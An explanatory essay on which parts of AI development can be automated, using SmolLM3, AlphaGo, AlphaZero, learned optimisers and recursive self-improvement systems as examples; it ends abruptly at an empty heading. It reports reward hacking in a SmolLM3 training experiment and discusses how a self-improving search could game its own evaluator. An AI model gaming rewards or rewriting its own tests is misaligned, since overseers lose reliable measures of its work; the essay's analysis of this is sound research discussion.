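# Which parts of AI research can be automated: parameters, data, objectives, architecture and code

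## AI development as a choice of five things

Automated AI research is the use of machines, now mostly AI models, to build better AI. Much of this work consists of making a choice, training a model, and checking whether the choice was good. How much of it a machine can take over depends on whether the choice concerns parameters, data, objectives, architecture or code.

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called parameters or weights, and a large model has many billions of them, none of them written by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, a training algorithm adjusts the parameters when the model makes mistakes on its training examples.

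AI development has five dimensions, each of which people can fix themselves or leave to a search by machine. They are the parameters, the training data, the objective, the architecture and the control code. The training data is the examples, tasks and environments the model learns from. The objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. The architecture is the structure of the computation in which the parameters sit. The control code is the programs that decide what runs, in what order and on what inputs. It consists of training code and the harness. Training code trains and serves the model, and extends down to the low-level routines on the chips. The harness is the software around a finished model that turns it into an agent able to use tools and carry out tasks.

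### One small model, from idea to finished system

In July 2025 Hugging Face, a company that publishes and hosts open AI models, released a language model named SmolLM3. It is far smaller than the leading models of 2026, but it is a useful example because the company published the recipe in *SmolLM3* (2025) and then described the false starts in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025).

The team began with the goal of building a model that could run on a phone, work in several languages, do mathematics and programming, and handle long documents. It had roughly three months. It chose a size of three billion parameters, which seemed large enough to be useful and small enough for a phone's memory. The architecture was a transformer, the standard design since 2017, which uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the parts of a text that matter for the current word. The team modified Meta's Llama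 version of it. One change made groups of attention units share stored information, which saves memory when the model runs. Another removed the signal for word position from every fourth layer, which helped with long texts.

The training data contained 11.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In the first stage it was 85% web text, 12% code and 3% mathematics; by the last stage it was 63% web text, 24% code and 13% mathematics. Intuition is not enough to find such a mixture. For example, Hugging Face warns that scientific papers can make small models worse because their style is so narrow, even though they seem ideal for training.

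For most of the training the objective was to predict the next token. The loss measures how badly the model does at this. If $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to a token $x_i$ after seeing the tokens before it, the loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

It is low when the model gave high probability to what actually came next. Gradient descent is the method for lowering it. The computer works out, for every parameter at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. It then moves each parameter a small step in the helpful direction, and repeats:

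$$\theta_{t} = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. SmolLM3's team used a refinement of this rule, with about 2.36 million tokens to a step, which works out at some 4.7 million steps. This long first phase is pretraining. It kept 384 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for 24 days, and it yields a base model, which has absorbed a great deal about text but does little except continue it.

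Spreading one computation over 384 chips requires training code, which can have bugs. The team had to restart the main run after a trillion tokens. The reset and debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour).

After pretraining, the team trained SmolLM3 in two shorter rounds, one on longer texts and one on written-out reasoning, and then did supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want. The team used 1.8 billion tokens of conversations, solved problems and tool use, and computed the loss only on the assistant's side of the conversation so that the model would not learn to imitate users. A further stage changed the objective again, training SmolLM3 to favour one kind of answer over another. For this, the team collected pairs of answers to the same question, one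 from a large model and one from a small model, and labelled the large model's answer as the better one.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts rather than copying example answers, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely. The score, or reward, may come from human judgements or from a mechanical check, such as a known answer or a unit test, in which case it is called a verifiable reward. Hugging Face left this stage out of the released SmolLM3, mostly for lack of time, but later tried it on mathematics problems with known answers to improve the mode in which the model answers briefly. The reward went up, but the answers grew much longer because the model had begun to reason at length in the mode meant for short replies. This is a mild case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.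 The team fixed this by penalising overlong answers. With the penalty set well, the model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition was nearly double what the earlier preference training had achieved.

People even helped set the final parameters. Tests after the preference stage showed that the model had become worse at handling long documents. The team traced this to the earlier round of training on written-out reasoning, and also to the preference data, whose examples were limited to 24,000 tokens. To fix it, the team averaged several versions of the model from the preference stage, then combined that average with an earlier version that handled long documents well, using weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

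After training, SmolLM3 still only produces text. It can write a request to look up the weather in Copenhagen, but a separate program has to read the request, run the lookup and return the result. This program is a harness, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "scaffolding".

### Two searches, one inside the other

The team arrived at this recipe partly through experiments. A configuration file held the settings in separate blocks for the data, the architecture and the optimiser. To test an idea, someone changed one block, trained a trial model, and compared it with the old one. Practitioners call such a trial an ablation, and the team ran more than a hundred for SmolLM3. The ablations and debugging used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

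So there were two searches going on. Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, gave this arrangement a general form, which stretches easily to the whole of AI development. Let $\theta$ again be the parameters, and let $\lambda$ stand for everything else: the training data $D$, the objective $O$, the architecture $A$ and the control code $C$. The inner search finds the parameters that minimise the loss once those four are settled:

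$$\theta^*(\lambda) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_\lambda(\theta), \qquad \lambda = (D, O, A, C).$$

(Where training raises a reward, take the loss to be the reward with a minus sign.) The outer search varies the four and keeps what does best:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} S(\theta^*(\lambda), \lambda).$$

Here $S$ is the outer score, the measure used to decide whether to keep a change, and $\Lambda$ is the search space, the set of options the search may try. The score depends on $\lambda$ directly as well as through $\theta^*$, since a better harness can raise a model's score without changing its parameters.

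One reason not to use the loss for both searches is overfitting. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation methods, notes that the outer objective uses held-out data so that the outer search cannot simply pick settings that suit the training examples. Franceschi and colleagues use the example of a model with a penalty on large parameters. The penalty is meant to make the model do better on new data, but it never improves the fit to the training data. An outer search that minimised only training error would therefore set the penalty to zero.

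The other reason is that a model with a lower loss is not necessarily more capable. Wikipedia is easier to predict than the open web, so a model trained on it shows a lower loss, but Hugging Face points out that it need not be the better model. The team relied on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, but these missed a bug that removed the instructions about which character to play from the fine-tuning data. Someone noticed the problem while chatting with the model, which ignored requests to talk like a pirate. The test scores looked fine before the repair and did not change after it.

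The two formulas simplify the real process somewhat. Training a large network stops after a set number of steps, before the loss reaches its true minimum. Franceschi and colleagues therefore replace the exact inner solution with the result of $T$ steps, and the outer search can then also vary details of the training method, such as the step size. Evaluating $S$ even once takes a lot of compute because it requires a whole training run, so the SmolLM3 team tested changes on 100 billion tokens or fewer, under 1% of the final amount. In the team's experience, a change that hurts in a small trial can be ruled out with confidence, but one that helps may not carry over to the full run.

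For most of the field's history, the inner search was automatic and people did the outer one. The inner search is easier because the loss varies smoothly with the parameters, so the gradient gives the direction in which to change them. Some outer searches were automatic too. Franceschi and colleagues reported that random search could handle a few dozen settings and statistical methods a few hundred, and that gradient methods had recently made it possible to tune as many settings as there are parameters. But gradient methods need settings that vary continuously. Replacing one program with another is a discrete change, so the search has to proceed by proposing a change, trying it and checking the score, and only people could propose changes worth trying.

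### Weston and Foerster's table

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta's AI laboratory FAIR sort the meanings of "self-improvement" by which of these choices the machine makes. They write that practical self-improvement had historically meant finding good weights without human intervention. From the 2010s on, researchers made large gains by scaling models up, but still only through the weights, while the architecture, data, objective, update rule and code stayed "mostly fixed".

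"Fixed" here means fixed for the machine, since people were changing all of these things throughout. The same paper lists some of the results: the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures with the network AlexNet, web text with large transformers, and checkable reasoning problems with reinforcement learning. Human researchers found each of these combinations after many dead ends. In the notation above, the claim is that machines searched over $\theta$ and people over $\lambda$.

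The table's five "learnable axes" are the five dimensions listed earlier, with control code labelled "overall code". A filled circle marks a learnable axis, and an empty circle marks a fixed one.

| Kind of self-improvement | Parameters | Training data | Objective | Architecture | Overall code | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic parameter optimisation | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | The model updates its weights on given data with a fixed objective |
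| Self-training on own generations or actions | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | The model learns from its own outputs and reasoning |
| Self-challenging, self-play and synthetic data | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | The model generates tasks and learns from them |
| Self-evaluation or self-reward | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | The model produces its own feedback or reward |
| Algorithm or architecture self-modification | ● | ○ | ● | ● | ● | The model changes its own structure, code or learning algorithm |
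| Recursive self-improvement | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | The system designs successively more capable versions of itself |
| Metaphorical or rhetorical usage | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Loose talk of progress or autonomy, as in media and industry narratives |

SmolLM3's pretraining belongs in the first row. The later reinforcement learning experiment belongs in the second, because the model learned from its own answers while the reward stayed as people had set it. The second and third rows have the same circles and differ only in where the problems come from. The update rule, listed among the things that stayed fixed, has no column.

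In the sixth row, people no longer do any of the outer search. Weston and Foerster described that vision as "currently theoretical". Less than a year later, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used the name for a working system. Their program rewrote the code of an AI research agent 99 times over eight days and kept a rewrite only if the new agent did better on hidden evaluations. It kept seven rewrites, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers at the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. The outer search was automated but narrow, because the underlying models stayed the same. Of the five columns, only the code varied, and only the harness part of it. No row of the table has that pattern. The engineers' own agent also proposed the rewrites, and when the researchers replaced it with one of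 the discovered agents, the results were too noisy to show whether the replacement was better at proposing them.

A circle also doesn't show how much freedom the machine had. In September 2026, the newsletter Turing Post distinguished the object being improved from the decisions the AI is allowed to make. It said a model may have a lot of freedom in writing a low-level routine and still need detailed guidance on the research question. It added that Anthropic, by its own account, had not achieved fully autonomous development of a successor model.

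Weston and Foerster drew up the table to argue against making its sixth row a goal. They want "co-improvement", in which AI does research with people, from picking the problem to analysing the errors, and both get better at it. They expect this to be safer, because people who take part at each step can steer the work, whereas an autonomous system may pursue a badly specified goal. They also expect it to be faster, because humans and AI are currently good at different things. They respond to the objection that researchers already work this way by arguing that AI became good at programming after developers worked specifically on that skill, and that collaboration on research needs the same focused work, with its own benchmarks and training data.

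Weston and Foerster argue for this but do not measure it. Human partners speed up the research only while they contribute something the AI lacks, and Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass people at every task in the long run. They also expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to end in a system that can improve itself. The case for safety does not depend on such a contribution, but it does require people to keep understanding the work well enough to steer it.

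## Can the five dimensions be separated?

Each circle in Weston and Foerster's table is either fixed or learnable, but a choice can also be partly automated. How far a dimension is automated depends on who sets the search space, who proposes changes within it, who scores them, and who accepts them as the starting point for the next round. If a machine does all four, the dimension is fully automated. Scoring here means deciding what to measure, since a computer nearly always does the calculation.

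Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, a survey of self-improving agents, write three of these steps as functions. If $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the system at round $t$, then

$$\mathcal{A}_{t+1} = R\big(\mathcal{A}_t,\, F(P(\mathcal{A}_t))\big).$$

$P$ builds a changed candidate, $F$ attaches feedback to it, and $R$ selects what to keep for the next round. Two methods that rewrite an agent's code can differ in who proposes the rewrites and in what feedback determines which ones are kept, though both would get the same circle under "overall code". Zhou and colleagues treat the choice of which parts of the system may change as a setting of $P$. That choice should be considered separately, because whoever makes it can determine much of the result before the search starts.

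Here are the answers for three awkward cases.

| Case | Sets the search space | Proposes | Scores | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search over learning rates | A person lists the values | A loop takes each value in turn | Held-out loss, which a person chose | A rule: lowest loss wins |
| AlphaZero's training games | People, through the rules of the game | The current network and its tree search | Nothing scores a game as training material | No test |
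| An agent that edits a training script | People choose the file it may edit | The agent | Held-out loss, in code the agent may not edit | A rule: keep the edit if the loss falls |

### Grid search, self-play and a script-editing agent

The learning rate is the step size $\eta$ in gradient descent. In a grid search, a person lists, say, five values and a program trains a model with each. The program saves labour, but the person has proposed every candidate.

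DeepMind's engineers started this way with other settings on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that testing one value of one setting took 1,000 games and about 6.7 hours on 400 chips. Testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days. The team switched to Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next values to try, those with the highest expected improvement. People still chose which settings to vary and what to measure, which was the win rate against a fixed opponent. In two rounds of tuning before the Lee Sedol match, the win rate against the untuned version rose from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4%.

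AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from data it generated entirely by playing against itself, while people supplied the rules, the loss and the architecture. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a run in which 5,000 of Google's TPU chips played games while 64 newer ones trained the network on those games. The chess version then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none.

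But AlphaZero never chose among its data. The network learned which positions were good from the result of each game, with no check on whether that game was worth learning from. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, came closer, because a new network took over generating games only if it won more than 55% of its games against the best earlier one. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually. Its search settings were also fixed during training, but Bayesian optimisation had found them for AlphaGo Zero, so an empty circle does not necessarily mean that a human chose the setting.

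Unlike a grid search, an agent that edits a training script, as in the researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, can propose changes that nobody listed in advance. However, its score and acceptance rule are as fixed as the grid search's.

### One change, two descriptions

The four questions assume that one can say which dimension a change belongs to. Often there are two correct answers.

Suppose a model trains on web text and code, and its average loss is currently 2.0 on the web text and 1.2 on the code. If the training program draws three web examples for every code example, the expected loss is

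$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 2.0 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 1.2 = 1.8.$$

Now let it draw equally from both, but multiply the web losses by 1.5 and the code losses by 0.5, which is again a ratio of 3 to 1:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1.5\times 2.0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.5\times 1.2 = 1.8.$$

The two expected losses match for every setting of the parameters, not just the one that gives 2.0 and 1.2. Both recipes therefore have the same average gradient and the same minimum, even though sampling is a choice about data and weighting is a choice about the objective. Using weights of 3 and 1 instead of 1.5 and 0.5 doubles the expected loss to 3.6. Since $\theta - \eta\nabla(2L) = \theta - 2\eta\nabla L$, this has the same effect on plain gradient descent as doubling the learning rate.

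The recipes do differ in practice. In 1,000 draws, 3-to-1 sampling uses about 250 code examples and equal sampling uses about 500, so equal sampling exhausts a small collection of code sooner. Weighting is also noisier. If individual gradients are about equally large in both sources, weighting raises their mean square by a quarter, because $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1.5^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.5^2 = 1.25$. The equivalence also covers only examples that already exist, so reweighting old games could not have given AlphaZero the new games it learned from.

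Objectives overlap with the update rule too. AlphaZero's loss for one position was

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the network's prediction of it, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ contains the move probabilities from the tree search, and $\mathbf{p}$ contains the network's own. The last term penalises large parameters. In plain gradient descent, it only multiplies every parameter by $1-2\eta c$ at each step before the rest of the update. A programmer could get the same network by deleting the term from the loss and adding this multiplication to the update rule.

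Parameters and architecture also overlap. Suppose a unit computes $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. If $w_2 = 0$, the unit gives the same output as one with no second connection. But if training continues, the gradient for $w_2$ is usually not zero, so the next step restores the connection unless something holds $w_2$ at zero. One can think of an architecture as a limit on parameter values, such as requiring $w_2 = 0$. Deleting the connection also saves memory and arithmetic, which a stored zero does not do by itself.

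AlphaGo's developers met a version of this. The program judged a position partly by quick simulated games, called roll-outs, and partly by a neural network, and a formula set the mix:

$$r(m,n) = \sigma\big(\sigma^{-1}(r_0) + a\,m + b\log n\big).$$

Here $m$ is the move number, $n$ is how often the search had visited the position, and $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. Tuning gave $b = 0$, which suggested that the formula did not need the visit count, so tuning numbers had also informed the formula's structure. Successive rounds of tuning put more and more weight on the neural network, and Chen, Huang and colleagues say this led the team to abandon roll-outs in later versions.

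A single fact about a problem can even be built into three dimensions: architecture, data and code. The rules of Go stay the same when a position is shifted, rotated or mirrored. AlphaGo Zero's network architecture accounted for shifts by applying the same weights at every point on the board. The training data included eight rotated and mirrored versions of each position. During play, the search program also rotated or mirrored each position at random before passing it to the network. Chess has no such general symmetry, because pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero used neither the extra training data nor the random rotation and mirroring.

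Code overlaps the most with the other dimensions. People write data pipelines, losses and architectures as programs, so a search over programs can reach all of them. *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, reproduces the edits that one autoresearch run kept, including a change to the network's depth, shorter attention windows, new learning rates, a smaller batch size and a different starting value for one parameter. All of them were made in a single file of about 630 lines. The agent could not edit a separate file that prepared the data, so its search did not cover all the code.

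It makes more sense to classify an edit by what it changes in training than by the medium it was written in. Making a network deeper is then an architecture change, regardless of who wrote the edit or where. Control code covers the remaining edits, such as a faster low-level routine that computes the same thing or a new order of tool calls in a harness. It also includes update rules, because no other category fits them better.

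### Settings that depend on one another

Clear labels would still not make the dimensions independent. AlphaGo's tuning showed how strongly one choice can depend on another even within a small part of a system. The best value of $r_0$ in the mixing formula depended heavily on the value of $a$, and attempts to tune them by hand had failed. The developers noticed that all the good combinations gave nearly the same mix, 0.48, at around move 150. They rewrote the formula so that its starting point was move 150 instead of move 0:

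$$r(m,n) = \sigma\big(\sigma^{-1}(r_{150}) + a\,(m-150) + b\log n\big).$$

This describes the same set of curves, since any $r_0$ and $a$ correspond to some $r_{150}$ and $a$, but the correlation disappeared. So whether two settings can be tuned separately depends partly on how people define them.

Rewriting does not always help. In some AlphaGo tasks, tuning the settings one at a time, or even in pairs, could not find the best values. The best values also changed with the conditions of play. To produce training data, the team ran fast versions of AlphaGo that took about a quarter of a second per move, and these needed very different settings from the match version. Moving from graphics chips to TPUs changed the best values again.

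### What has no column

The move to TPUs changed the hardware, which is not one of the table's five columns. Hardware stays fixed in most experiments, but a search can vary it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, gives the example of Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to evolve programs and found ways to simplify the circuits of AI chips.

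The update rule also has no column, although Weston and Foerster mention a changed "learning algorithm" in their row on self-modification. They presumably count it under code or the objective, and AlphaZero's penalty term shows that either classification can be correct.

Evaluation is the strongest candidate for a sixth dimension. Chen, Wang and Qu give it its own category, with 318 papers on automated judges, reward models and other evaluators, because every loop of self-improvement relies on some signal to stand in for human judgement. But adding it to the other five raises a logical problem. The outer search picks whatever maximises the score $S$. If $S$ can also change and nothing else constrains it, the easiest way to maximise it is to choose a score that gives every model full marks. A search over evaluators therefore needs a standard outside it, which somebody has to set. The essay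 *Recursive Self-Improvement* makes this point in practical terms, arguing that an agent may edit its prompts, tools and memory, but someone else should control the test.

Machines can still do part of this work. Chen, Wang and Qu describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran several weeks of further training on a 30-billion-parameter model without human intervention. At one point its development score reached record highs, but its results on the external target, which people had set, did not improve to match. The system detected the mismatch and corrected its working measure, treating a very high development score as evidence against a candidate.

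Choosing a problem comes before any of this because it determines what the score should measure. Chen, Wang and Qu divide this choice into judging a proposed direction, which resembles other kinds of checking, and coming up with directions. They concede that their classification takes the objective as given and cannot show whether it is still worth pursuing. Weston and Foerster include identifying problems in a separate table of research activities for people and AI to share, along with creating benchmarks, analysing errors and designing infrastructure.

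### Other ways to divide the work

Chen, Wang and Qu instead classify systems by what they improve: their behaviour in use, their policy through training, their evaluator, or the research process. This groups changing a model's weights during use with editing its harness, rather than with ordinary training. They also classify systems by whether a person reviews each change, people audit the results of an automatic score, or nobody reviews anything. Nearly all the papers fall in the middle group. This scale of human review is simpler than the four questions, but it merges scoring with acceptance and leaves out who set the search space.

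*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a three-level scheme, proposed by Roman Yampolskiy in 2015, that considers whether a system gets better at improving itself. The lowest level is self-modification, which need not improve anything. Weak self-improvement, such as automated architecture search, raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement also improves the system's ability to find improvements. The circles don't show this difference, so a machine could search all five dimensions with a procedure that never gets better and still have the same row as one capable of recursive self-improvement.

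Other schemes sort the work by activity. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), eight researchers described a cycle of hypotheses, experiments and results. Planning was important but seemed to take relatively little time, while coding and debugging took a lot. All eight expected engineering to drive automation over the following five years, but they disagreed about how fast. Their examples included architecture design, dataset curation and low-level chip code, so the same activities occur in several of the five dimensions.

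Owen's employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since produced a much finer list, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database of about 1,000 American occupations. It divides AI research into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Epoch's staff decided against sorting tasks by stage of model development, partly because "writing code for experiments" would appear in several stages. They split a task when its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times. They say the categories still overlap and need more work. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used the six phases to classify what its researchers' coding agents were doing.

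Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) has only two categories. Engineering covers code, infrastructure and overseeing training, while research covers choosing experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to try next. But the remaining weakness Anthropic reports, choosing goals, affects both. Fixing a broken export button and deciding what a team should build next quarter are different sorts of task, even if both are engineering. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated science, addresses this difference with five levels of autonomy, based on who controls the workflow, carries it out, validates the results and takes responsibility for them. The four questions don't cover responsibility, which a machine doesn't take on just by accepting its own changes.

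Lists of activities are better for finding out what work people still do, but the five dimensions are better for describing an experiment, provided the description goes beyond "fixed" or "learnable". In AlphaZero, for example, gradient descent searched the parameters, self-play produced the games without selecting them, people fixed the loss and the architecture, and the search settings came from an earlier automatic search. We can't use this description to work out how much of AlphaZero's strength came from data and how much from architecture, because some changes could count as either, and the value of a change to one can depend on the state of the other.

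## Parameters and the rule that updates them

Weston and Foerster note that computers have searched for models' parameters since the days of linear models, the simplest kind of machine learning. For neural networks, the search needs a gradient, and backpropagation is the usual algorithm for computing it. *Automated Deep Learning*, by Dong, Kedziora and colleagues, traces the algorithm's derivation to the 1960s and its first working versions to the 1970s, decades before computers were fast enough to use it on large networks.

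### One step of gradient descent

Take a model with two parameters that predicts $y = wx + b$, and two training examples: $y=3$ when $x=1$, and $y=5$ when $x=2$. Start with $w=1$ and $b=0$. The model predicts 1 and 2, which is too low by 2 and 3. If the loss is the average squared error, then

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(w+b-3)^2 + (2w+b-5)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(4+9) = 6.5.$$

The gradient has one entry for each parameter:

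$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (w+b-3) + 2(2w+b-5) = -8, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (w+b-3)+(2w+b-5) = -5.$$

Both derivatives are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step adds 0.8 to $w$ and 0.5 to $b$. The model now predicts 2.3 and 4.1, and the loss is 0.65, a tenth of what it was.

The result depends heavily on the learning rate. At 0.01 the loss falls only to 5.64, while at 0.5 the step overshoots and the loss rises to 38.25. In this example, any rate above about 0.29 makes the loss grow without limit over repeated steps. The loss curves about 47 times more sharply in one direction than in another, so a rate that is safe in the steep direction makes slow progress in the shallow one.

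The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 379 billion parameters and was trained in 450,000 such steps. Backpropagation finds all the derivatives in one backward pass through the layers. Each step used about 34 million of the 15.1 trillion training tokens, so its gradient was only an estimate of the true one. One can work out a safe learning rate in advance for two parameters, but not for a large network, because its loss is not a simple bowl.

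### What the step takes as given

The learning rate is one of several choices to make before gradient descent can start. The schedule changes that rate over the run, the batch size sets how much data is used to compute each gradient, and the initialisation sets the random values the parameters start from. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates. AdamW, for example, averages recent gradients and gives each parameter its own step size, which helps with uneven curvature. It also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step (weight decay).

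Practitioners call such settings hyperparameters. Update rules count as control code in the five-way division, but *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) puts them in a separate category with schedules and stopping rules.

The simplest way to automate these choices is to search over them. Random search often beats a grid when only some settings matter. A grid with three values each for the learning rate and one other setting takes nine runs but tries only three learning rates, whereas nine random combinations try nine. Bayesian optimisation, which AlphaGo's developers used, saves more runs by taking the results so far and using them to choose which settings to try next.

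None of these is practical for a large model if every trial is a full training run. Five values for each of five settings make 3,125 combinations. SmolLM3's main run took 276,480 GPU-hours, so a full grid of runs that size would take 864 million. Even a Bayesian search with 50 trials would take 50 times as many GPU-hours as the main run. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, calls traditional search infeasible at this scale for that reason.

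### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Developers therefore search on small models and extrapolate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this, fitting and transfer.

Fitting means finding the best learning rate at several small sizes and extending the trend. The K2-Horizon team found that it fell roughly with the square root of the number of parameters in use:

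$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto N^{-1/2}.$$

A model four times as large should have half the learning rate. The team's 7-billion-parameter model used a rate of $3\times10^{-4}$. The largest model uses about 23.6 billion of its parameters for each token, so the rule gives a rate of about $1.6\times10^{-4}$, and the team used $1.4\times10^{-4}$.

Transfer relies on theory about how settings should change with size. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) writes it as

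$$H^*_{\text{large}} = H^*_{\text{small}}\,\frac{H^0_{\text{large}}}{H^0_{\text{small}}},$$

where $H^*$ is the best value of a setting and the theory supplies the ratio on the right. The best-known version is the maximal update parametrisation, or μP. For the hidden layers of a network trained with Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, it gives a network four times as wide a quarter of the learning rate. It also prescribes the initialisation.

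μP deals with bigger models but not directly with longer training on more data, as *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) points out. The same paper argues that developers should transfer an "effective" learning rate, which depends on weight decay as well.

Interpreting small experiments also takes judgement. The K2-Horizon team first planned a batch of 67 million tokens, close to the size used for an earlier DeepSeek model. It tested scaled-down versions of this batch on three small models, trying nine learning rates for each, and compared them with batches half the size. The smaller batches cut the training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%. On held-out data the gain was only 1.1% for one model and 0.4% for another, and the third got 0.1% worse. The team halved the planned batch. A program could run all these trials, but people had to decide whether such mixed evidence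 justified changing the main run.

### Learning the update rule

A more ambitious approach is to replace the optimiser itself with a small neural network. A learned optimiser $f_\phi$ takes in the gradient and its recent history for each parameter, and returns an update:

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - \eta\, f_\phi(\text{gradient}, \text{history}).$$

The outer search is over $\phi$, the parameters of the small network. The score is usually the loss of the models this network trains, summed over training and averaged over several tasks. Differentiating through thousands of training steps gives very noisy gradients, so researchers usually nudge $\phi$ in random directions, compare the resulting losses, and move it in the directions that gave lower losses.

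The largest attempt was VeLO, from 2022. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that training it took 4,000 TPU-months, about ten times the compute used for GPT-3. VeLO beat Adam on a wide variety of tasks but did not generalise to tasks with more than about 600 million parameters.

Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo2, a learned optimiser, in 4.5 GPU-hours. They trained it on tiny networks that classified images of 8 by 8 pixels, then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than those networks. On the language model, Celo2 beat a tuned AdamW and was competitive with Muon, a newer hand-designed optimiser. On Atari games it roughly matched AdamW. However, the researchers made the problem easier by leaving the learning rate to the user, and they tried seven values for each test. Celo2 also borrows its treatment of whole matrices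 from Muon.

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason why learned optimisers do badly in long runs. The practice runs used to train them always start from scratch, so they spend too much time on the easy early steps and too little on the later ones, where training tends to fail. The paper's method, ELO, saves the state with the lowest loss and starts many practice runs from there. It also trains the learned optimiser to imitate an existing optimiser at first, then gradually removes this guidance so that it can outperform the existing one.

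With this training, Celo2's design beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, Muon did best. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on about 1,500 times as many tokens, so these results are weak evidence about whether a learned optimiser would work in a run of that length. Huang and colleagues say that hand-designed optimisers still dominate in practice.

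A search can also produce a rule that people can read. Lion, which updates parameters using only the sign of a momentum term, came from a search over symbolic formulas. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, says such a rule is easier to analyse than a neural network but needs careful testing at full scale, because the search may have used small models.

AI agents now propose update rules too. In *CliffSearch* (2026), a system of agents started from Muon, Adam and AdamW and evolved variants over three generations on a small transformer. One candidate mainly fixed a bug in its parent, and the system's reviewer gave it three out of five for originality. The experiment used the same hyperparameters for every candidate. This comparison takes little compute, but a rule that wins it may still perform worse than a properly tuned Muon.

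### DiscoRL

Reinforcement learning leaves more for a search to discover, because a reward indicates how well an agent did but not how to change each of its predictions and decisions. Researchers worked out the standard rules for making these changes over many years. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the basic concepts in those rules, such as the value function, which estimates future reward.

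Google DeepMind's DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) searches for the whole update rule. Each agent makes extra predictions whose meaning nobody has specified. A second network, the meta-network, defines the loss that trains both these predictions and the agent's behaviour. The meta-network starts out random. Many agents use it to learn in different environments, and their performance provides a gradient for improving it.

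The search adjusts the meta-network's parameters and scores them by how well the agents perform. It changes both the loss and the update rule, but the environments still set the reward.

DeepMind trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged to train agents on two new sets of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. It trained a second version, Disco103, on all three sets and tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Across these benchmarks, the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing ones, and they improved with more numerous and varied training environments. Some of the unspecified predictions came to forecast large rewards and how uncertain the agent's future choices would be.

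The rules worked in environments quite unlike those that produced them, which is stronger evidence than the results for learned optimisers. But people chose the environments and designed the meta-network, and every benchmark was a game or simulated world where a program can quickly measure success. Far fewer such measurements are available when training a language model to do research.

### The optimisers in large open models

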